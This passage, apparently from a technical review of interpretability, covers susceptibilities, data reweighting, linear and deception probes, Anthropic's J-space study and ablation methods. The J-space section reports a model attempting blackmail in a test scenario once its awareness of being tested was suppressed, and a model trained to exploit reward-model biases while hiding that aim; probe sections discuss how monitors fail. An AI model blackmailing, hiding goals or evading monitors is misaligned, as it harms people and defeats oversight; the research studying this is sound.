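where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the loss counts. If the example's share of the data grows by a small amount h, the average loss changes by h(ℓ − L). This multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)), so settings that do badly on the example become rarer. If φ also tends to be high in those settings, its average falls, at a rate of nβ times the covariance. Dividing by nβ gives the formula. Researchers can therefore calculate the response from the undisturbed cloud, without retraining the network on altered data.

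Suppose four sampled settings of a head have φ values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the excess losses for "Lovelace" after "Ada" are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The average of the products is 0.15 and the product of the averages is 0.12, so the covariance is 0.03 and χ is −0.03. Changes to the head that harm the network overall also tend to make "Lovelace" less likely, which suggests the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. When χ is positive, harmful changes tend to make the continuation more likely, which suggests the head normally makes it less likely. They call this suppression. They interpret the signs only after subtracting each head's average over all examples.

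The weight settings come from an algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). For each component, it works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights w* and freeze everything outside the component.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of text and move the free weights slightly downhill.
3. Pull them slightly back towards w*, so that the samples stay near the trained network.
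4. Add a little random noise.
5. After a set number of such steps, record φ and the loss on every example under study, then continue.

Steps 2 to 4 make up a single update,

w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise

where ε is the step size and γ the strength of the pull. Researchers run several independent chains of updates and calculate the covariances from all the records.

### A known circuit and an unknown structure

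Baker and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Earlier work had identified an induction circuit of five heads in the same model, with two induction heads in the second layer and three supporting heads in the first. They estimated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately.

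The first component explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It was nearly the same for all heads and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it had positive weights on the five heads of the circuit and negative weights on the other eleven. The circuit's heads stood out in the same way in all four networks trained from different random seeds.

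This is good evidence that the analysis detected the circuit, because it used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. However, the second component describes an opposition between the five heads, which favour repeating earlier sequences, and the rest of the network, which tends to suppress that repetition.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. Susceptibilities for induction examples stayed small until about step 2,000, rose slowly, and then rose rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. Other measurements had already shown that the circuit formed in this period. To look for further structure, they mapped the examples with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces the number of dimensions in data while keeping close neighbours together where possible.

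On these maps, spaces that follow other spaces split off from the main body during training and ended up forming what Wang and colleagues call a "spacing fin", ordered by how many spaces came before. They infer that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly with many heads at once. The fin is a better candidate for a collective mode than the induction circuit, since no small group of heads obviously accounts for it. However, Wang and colleagues had no explanation of how the counting works, and the fin might not appear if the text were split into tokens differently.

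### Why similar examples should form clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, connect these responses to the modes of the data. They prove that the susceptibilities of an example with context x and next token y are a sum over pairs of patterns,

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − constant

where α stands for a pattern over contexts and β for a pattern over next tokens. The number s_αβ is the context's weight in pattern α multiplied by the token's weight in pattern β, so it depends only on the text. The network's response to that pair of patterns is χ_αβ, a list with one number per component.

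If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their examples have similar values of s and therefore similar susceptibilities. When many examples share a strong pattern and the network responds strongly to it, their susceptibilities should be close together. The network barely responds to a pattern it has not learned, so examples that differ only in that pattern have nearly the same susceptibilities.

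The sum follows from the linearity of covariance, but it does not guarantee clusters. A cluster needs members that lie close together and a gap around them, and nothing in the formula produces gaps. Most examples also mix several patterns. In the table above, all four combinations of context and token have values of s that are equal in size on every pair of patterns and differ only in sign. A capital after A and a newline after B have the same sign on the contrast pair, because both are the expected continuation, and only the pairs that mix uniform and contrast patterns distinguish them. As Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, the decomposition is useful when a few patterns dominate each example. Whether this happens in real text has to be tested.

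### The spectrum of Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They took 780,000 examples from the Pile, 60,000 from each of 13 sources, including computer code, court opinions, medical abstracts and emails. For each component they ran four chains of 100 recorded samples, with 55 updates between samples. They represented each example as a list of 32 susceptibilities, one for each component, and subtracted the list's average to remove the response that all components share.

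They did not pick out clusters by eye. They linked each example to its 45 nearest neighbours and measured the conductance of groups of examples, which is roughly

conductance = links that leave the group / all links of its members

A well-separated group has a conductance near 0, and a random group has one near 1. The algorithm takes a random walk along the links from a randomly chosen example, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks examples by how often the walk reaches them and cuts the ranking where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance. It rejects the group if it has fewer than 20 members or contains almost everything the walk reached, since the walk probably began at an isolated point or inside the large undivided mass in the middle. It then repeats the search, starting only from examples it hasn't yet dealt with, until fewer than 0.1% remain.

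The search produced 510 clusters. One contains 7,071 prepositions, and others contain months and seasons, the contents of closing HTML tags, or variable names after a multiplication sign. The same token often falls into different clusters depending on its use. Asterisks that mean multiplication are separate from those that mark italics, and brackets that open a function's arguments are separate from those that label an option in a list. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of the cluster's examples.

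Gordon and colleagues tested whether the results depend on what the network has learned by repeating the analysis with random noise added to the trained weights, regardless of its effect on the loss. This produced only 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied on average, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Noise alone therefore recovers some of the structure, but much of it depends on the loss around the trained weights.

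They also looked for matching latents in sparse autoencoders trained on a related model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller model. A latent matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the final token in at least 80% of the sampled examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match, and almost all the matching latents were active in less than 5% of examples from other clusters. Agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but the test is fairly lenient. The three autoencoders had about 98,000 latents in total, and many clusters centre on a single token, such as an opening bracket. A latent that only detects this token could match the cluster without sharing its finer distinctions.

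Finally, Gordon and colleagues measured whether the 510 clusters held together in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In all five, the clusters' conductance was well below that of random groups, so they are not an accident of one small network. But all these models learned from the same text, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on different data. A fresh search in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, most of which showed patterns already seen in Pythia-14M. Larger models presumably have more internal structure, so the drop more likely reflects the difficulty of measuring it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may be noisier and distances less informative in these models, and that responses to more modes may blur the clusters.

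### Choosing data to produce a wanted structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data alters the network, researchers can also run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities, and solve for the smallest change in the data that gives the wanted change in structure. If the target is one of the table's own modes, the solution is to reweight the data along the pattern paired with it. No reweighting can produce a change that lies outside all the modes, at least in this approximation.

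They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They scored every training token on the second principal component, where strongly negative scores indicate induction patterns. They then trained new models, four per weighting, with the loss on such tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with normal weighting typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weighting often had three.

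The intervention worked in both directions, but this is a modest test of the theory, because anyone who knows what induction heads do could guess that a network will not develop them without repeated sequences to learn from. Removing the induction tokens also changed responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets, so the control was not perfectly selective. All three altered weightings gave a higher loss on ordinary text than normal training did.

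A more demanding experiment trained a transformer to classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but the wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted sequences show which rule it has learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

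Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution, to favour one rule over the other. Halving the tolerated rise in loss shrinks the volume of weight settings that stay within it by a factor of about 2^λ. In Bayesian learning, if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ becomes more probable. They therefore looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, assuming that ordinary training also tends toward solutions with lower λ.

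The susceptibilities pointed to two kinds of examples. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to close brackets before opening them, and should do the same to counting. Wang and Murfet made a dataset enriched with each kind and trained 100 networks on each, as well as 100 on the original data:

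| Training data | Predicted effect | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Favours counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Favours nesting | 0.497 |

With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, and λ rose for the nesting rule as predicted. The other dataset also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by lowering λ for both rules, and much more for nesting, rather than by raising λ for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes. They had replaced nearly a fifth of the original examples in one dataset and about a third in the other.

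So researchers can use susceptibilities to find data that change which of two algorithms a network learns. Ordinary accuracy scores could not have guided this choice, because both algorithms give the same answers on all the training data. But λ fell unexpectedly, so the correct forecast of the outcome does not confirm the explanation behind it, and anyone using the method would have to retrain the network and check.

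### Sampling, scale and the distance to capabilities

No one can yet compare a cluster with the mode that supposedly produced it, because the modes come from the true probabilities of every next token in every context, and most long contexts occur only once in any collection of text. Gordon and colleagues therefore present the link between clusters and dominant modes as a hypothesis. Chen and Murfet add that, under certain assumptions, estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends partly on β. Susceptibilities rely on the same sampling, so they may also miss rare patterns in text, which can still matter for how a model behaves.

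The sampling is another weak point. Baker and colleagues say the effect of its settings is poorly understood, and the problem seems to get worse in larger models. When *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied SGLD to the components of a much larger model, the weights moved well beyond the intended neighbourhood. The study therefore treats the results as responses to large disturbances, whereas the formula for χ assumes infinitesimal ones. Even with perfect sampling, a susceptibility describes an average over hypothetical weight settings. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts this with what a network does when its training actually continues, which is what a developer would want to know.

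Most of this work has been limited to small models because the measurements require so much computation. Those for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall with larger models and better methods. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since estimated susceptibilities in Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

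Getting from token clusters to capabilities is harder to achieve with more computing power, because each susceptibility concerns one next token, while planning or deception would extend over many. The closest result so far is a set of linked clusters in Pythia-14M that covers the successive parts of an HTML tag, from the opening bracket to the closing tag, but these clusters mostly reflect the code's form rather than its content. To find planning this way, researchers would have to collect examples that require it and show that they share a response that grammar, topic and format do not explain.

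Susceptibilities are also impractical for monitoring a model in use. With the settings for Pythia-14M, scoring one new text would require running it through 400 altered copies of the network for each of 32 components, or 12,800 copies.

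## How are modes read from a network's activations?

Reading a mode from activations takes far less computation than estimating susceptibilities. It requires one ordinary run of the model and one dot product per token, so a developer could do it for every conversation with the model. The hard part is finding the right direction and showing that it measures what its name suggests.

### From contrasting inputs to a score

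Suppose researchers want a direction for dishonesty. They usually go through six steps:

1. Choose contrasting inputs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe a typical contrast, in which the same true statements follow an instruction to be honest in one set and an instruction to be untruthful in the other.
2. Choose a layer and token positions. Many studies try every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data, which they set aside for such choices. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that choosing the layer by its final test score would make the probe look better than it is. A common position is the marker that ends the model's turn. It is the same token in every example, so its activations can differ only because of the text before it.
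3. Run the model on all inputs and record the activation h at the chosen places.
4. Extract a direction w.
5. Score new inputs with the dot product w · h, sometimes adding a constant.
6. Test the scores on data of another kind, such as different topics or a different style of lie.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means every dishonest answer scores higher than every honest one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every dishonest answer scores lower.

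### Four ways to extract a direction

The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

It requires no training, so it works with few examples. It assumes that the property shifts activations by roughly the same amount each time, and it doesn't account for how the coordinates vary together within each group.

A trained linear probe, usually logistic regression, instead adjusts w to make the scores fit the labels as well as possible. It can account for correlated coordinates, but it will also use anything else that happens to separate the training examples. It assumes that a flat boundary can divide the groups. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) checks this assumption by training a small nonlinear network on the same layer. If that network does much better, one direction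 does not capture the whole signal.

Principal component analysis can find a mode from the differences between paired activations, such as those for an honest and a dishonest version of the same statement. It returns the direction along which these differences are largest. That direction represents honesty only if the two versions don't differ more in some other way.

The last method starts from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers select the latents, often 16 or 128, whose average activity differs most between the groups, and train a linear probe on those alone. They assume that the autoencoder has already learned a latent for the concept, or a few latents that together represent it.

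### When the best reader is not the mode

These methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose dishonest answers have average activation (1, 0) and honest ones (−1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so an answer with an unusually high first coordinate tends to have a high second one too.

The difference of means points along (1, 0). Along this direction, the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the separation d is 2 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

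The best linear probe also takes the covariance matrix Σ into account:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which points along (1, −0.8)

The averages are still 2 apart in w · h, but the variance is now 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6 and the separation is 2/0.6, or 3.33. The first principal component of the pooled data, with equally large groups, does worse than either:

| Method | Direction | Separation | AUROC |
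|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.87, 0.48) | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Best linear probe | (1, −0.8) | 3.33 | 0.99 |

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so by itself it carries no information about honesty. The probe uses it to estimate and subtract the noise in the first coordinate. Anyone who assumed that the probe's weights described the mode would wrongly conclude that dishonesty lowers the second coordinate.

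The mistake also affects control. Pushing the average honest activation along (1, −0.8) until its first coordinate reaches 1 takes it to (1, −1.6). After accounting for the correlation, this point is about 2.7 standard deviations from the average dishonest activation, in a region where the network rarely operates. Pushing along the difference of means instead takes it to (1, 0), which is the average dishonest activation.

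### Controls, and the mistakes they prevent

A probe's high score can be misleading, for example when the probe has learned the task itself with little help from the structure of the activations. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels and training a control probe on them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes on a parity task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

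Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task but reduced selectivity from 26.0 points to 4.5, so the nonlinear probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

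This measure assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, because the activations may also carry information that makes the random task easier. Researchers can also shuffle labels in a way that controls for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied activations copied from a model's written reasoning. Those from earlier positions succeeded more often than those from later ones, so a probe could have predicted success from position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes still beat their controls.

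A second mistake is to attribute a probe's success to the network's internal state when the text alone could explain it. To check for this, the probe can be compared with a classifier that sees only the text, typically one that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained such a classifier to detect flattering agreement. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, its AUROC was 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifier. The probes may still have picked up a real internal state, but their scores are weak evidence for one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes had a clearer advantage over word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal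 in Small Language Models* (2026) reports only how far a probe exceeds the strongest text baseline.

Testing a probe on topics and formats absent from its training data helps show whether it detects the intended property or just a feature of the dataset. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, subjects it had not been trained on. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned that template. A test with a new format could have revealed this, unlike a test with only new topics.

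Comparing the extracted direction with random directions shows whether it separates the groups unusually well. If the groups differed by one standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent coordinates, as they might if they were in different languages, a random direction would typically separate them by about one standard deviation, giving an AUROC of about 0.76.

### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

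If latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, probes built on them should need less data and work better in new conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and recorded activations at the last token of each text.

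They simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured how test scores change when SAE probes are added to five ordinary methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or groups were unbalanced, and they did not beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

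They also generalised worse than logistic regression on eight tasks with shifted test data. In one of these, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing latents with irrelevant descriptions helped on two of three tasks, but only by 0.024 and 0.052, so most of the loss came from latents that were relevant but too narrow.

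Earlier work at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that it may have come from a weak comparison. When they let SAE probes use every token of a text but gave ordinary probes only the last one, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also use every token.

The latents helped people notice flaws in the data. One latent mostly responded to punctuation, but it separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this flaw by looking at the tokens that logistic regression scored highest. On a set of grammar judgements with many wrong labels, however, a single latent classified the mislabelled sentences correctly considerably more often than logistic regression did.

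These tests cannot show whether the dictionary or the way of using it is at fault, since nobody knows Gemma's true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. On F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses, linear probes averaged 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the autoencoder's errors to estimating how much of every feature is present in a single pass. In its toy example, a slower method that solves for these amounts separately for each activation recovers the features. It adds that linear probes also fail on new combinations of concepts when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

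### Probes for lies

Dishonesty has no agreed labels, unlike parts of speech, and it nearly always occurs with something else, such as an instruction to deceive. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on contrasts with this confound. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt three of these probes, along with others from earlier work, and looked for conditions in which truth varies independently of what usually accompanies it.

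One study collected 8,916 answers from three models to factual questions. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study counts the false answers as lies because they contradict the same model's answers as an assistant. This is debatable, since an actor who speaks a false line is not lying, but the study argues that users face the same false content either way.

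In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, and most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But a classifier given only the prompt would have had an AUROC of 1, because every false answer came after a role-play instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its answer was either "(13)" or "[11]".

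| Probe | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy, paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe scored below chance on the formatting test except one, and that one's ranking was backwards on two of the other tests. Most of these probes had evidently learned a direction closer to obedience than to truth. The objection about actors does not apply here, because writing 11 in the right kind of bracket does not involve playing a role.

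The new probe is ordinary logistic regression, trained on simple facts. In some of the training questions, the prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer is not always the obedient or the more probable one. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the data to remove that shortcut. Its score of 0.976 under role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no such roles. Other shortcuts probably remain, however. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known shortcuts, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

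Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reaches a similar conclusion about changes in writing style. Probes trained in the standard way were fragile, but adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. In both studies, the choice of training examples made a large difference while the probes remained linear. Neither study shows how well such a probe would detect deception that a model engages in for its own reasons.

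### A shared space for reportable concepts

All these probes require someone to name a property and collect examples of it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead took their directions from the network's own vocabulary. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes run unnoticed in the brain, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use.

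Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would shift the final residual stream at the same token and all later ones. The answer for one pair of tokens is a matrix of derivatives. They average it over token pairs and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream at t′) / ∂(residual stream at t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If an activation has a large dot product with the direction for "spider", it would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Averaging across contexts removes effects that depend on one particular sentence.

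There are more of these directions than dimensions, so combinations of them can describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together positive multiples of a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space contains many possible modes, but only a few are active at once. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, and its contents are interpretable only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

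To test whether the model uses these directions, researchers swapped the amounts of two of them and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without mentioning a spider. After they swapped "spider" and "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction partly encoded the answer "8".

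Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with everything outside it. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each intermediate concept and split it into a J-space part, with about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. A probe could therefore be accurate while relying mostly on the remainder, which has little effect on the model's reasoning.

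The same direction also worked in different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present, as with numbers.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification.

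The J-space can also reveal what a model leaves unsaid. In a test scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 the means to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared there. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and hide this aim, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was simple arithmetic, and they never appeared in the comparison model. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count, and an auditor who did not know the hidden aim would have had to notice them among many others.

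According to the workspace claim, the model can report a small part of its activity, and this part responds to instructions, carries intermediate steps and serves many tasks, while much routine processing bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture, which relies on feedback loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. They also take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings neither demonstrate such experience nor rule it out. Anthropic invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache report that the study changed during their review, partly in response to their questions.

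The J-lens's main limitations for monitoring are that it covers only concepts with a single-token name and that some of its readings make no sense to the people who inspect them. A misaligned behaviour that training has made routine might also bypass the J-space, as the Spanish continuation did. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, so a model could have a hidden plan even if the J-lens shows no suspicious words.

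## Does a capability belong to a few parts or to many acting together?

Researchers cannot tell from a direction in the residual stream which heads and neurons produced it, so they change a component's output while the model runs and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation removes the output or replaces it with something uninformative, while activation patching replaces it with the same component's output from a different run.

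### What to put in place of a component's output

Every component adds something to the residual stream, so an ablation needs a substitute. The common choices answer different questions:

| Method | Substitute for the output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | Does it matter that the output varies with the input? |
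| Resample ablation | Its output on a randomly drawn input | Does the output have to fit this particular input? |
| Activation patching | Its output on a chosen input, usually one that differs in a single respect | Does the component carry information about that difference? |

Replacing a component's output with zeros can disrupt later layers even if that output is the same for every input, because those layers learned to work with it. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which keeps the constant part. Patching is the most specific of the four methods. If researchers copy one head's output from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is", and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the head carries information about the country.

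Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all four methods on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ only in one detail, which makes one true and the other false. The dose λ measures how much of a component's true-or-false signal remains after the substitution:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the substituted activation, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the opposite statement's signal.

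Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint m is 4. For the true statement, Δ is −2 and the dose is λ = v − 4. Mean ablation with v = 4 gives a dose of 0, as intended. Zero ablation gives −4, which reverses the signal at four times its normal strength. For the false statement, λ = 4 − v, so zero ablation gives +4 and makes the signal four times stronger. Resample ablation leaves the signal alone or reverses it, depending on whether the randomly drawn statement is true or false. Even mean ablation can give extreme doses for individual pairs, because a small Δ magnifies any distance between the average and the midpoint.

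The effect of removing a component can depend considerably on what replaces it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) removed attention heads from Gemma-2-9B-it. Zeroing one head in layer 22 changed the model's output roughly 7 to 12 times as much as replacing the head with its average. By their definition, a high ratio means that the average was a good substitute, so most of the effect of zeroing came from losing the constant part of the head's output. They interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that the average cannot replace the head.

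### When damages do not add up

Removing one component at a time can mislead with any substitute, because the effect of a component may depend on which others are present. The interaction between two components measures this dependence:

interaction = damage from removing both − sum of the damages from removing each alone

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
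| Independent parts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Backups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Chain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

If components A and B back each other up, either can perform most of the task without the other, so ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant. In a chain, where B processes A's output, losing either component does as much damage as losing both, so the damage from the two single ablations adds up to twice the damage from ablating both together.

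Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a real case of backups in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that help write the correct name. The model's margin is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", and removing all three heads lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads made up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed these backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. In another test, the researchers removed the three main heads but held the backups at the outputs they produce in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in the backups sustains the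 behaviour.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even these eleven heads form 2,047 possible groups. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known group and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed group, including those that involve three or more heads. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablations. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when they first removed other groups of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, so damage in general does not explain the result.

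The method needs a known group to start from, and it works less well elsewhere. In tests on this and other mechanisms, the growth in a head's effect agreed with its measured contribution to repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Some abilities depend on more heads than a search for a main group and its backups would suggest. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) built 54 sets of heads whose removal pushed a model's language towards a chosen type of impairment. With a set removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly, down from 8.5 when intact. Restoring the most helpful single head raised the median to 5.5, and restoring the whole set raised it to 8. The procedure favours large sets, because it adds heads only when no single head produces the impairment. But it did not determine how much restoring one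 head would help, so the small gain suggests that the damage was spread across the set.

### Backups or counterweights

According to Ahmad and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in 2023 in the layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to the model's final rescaling step, just before the unembedding, which enlarges what remains when removing a component shrinks the residual stream. They attributed another part to neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that this "self-repair" is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

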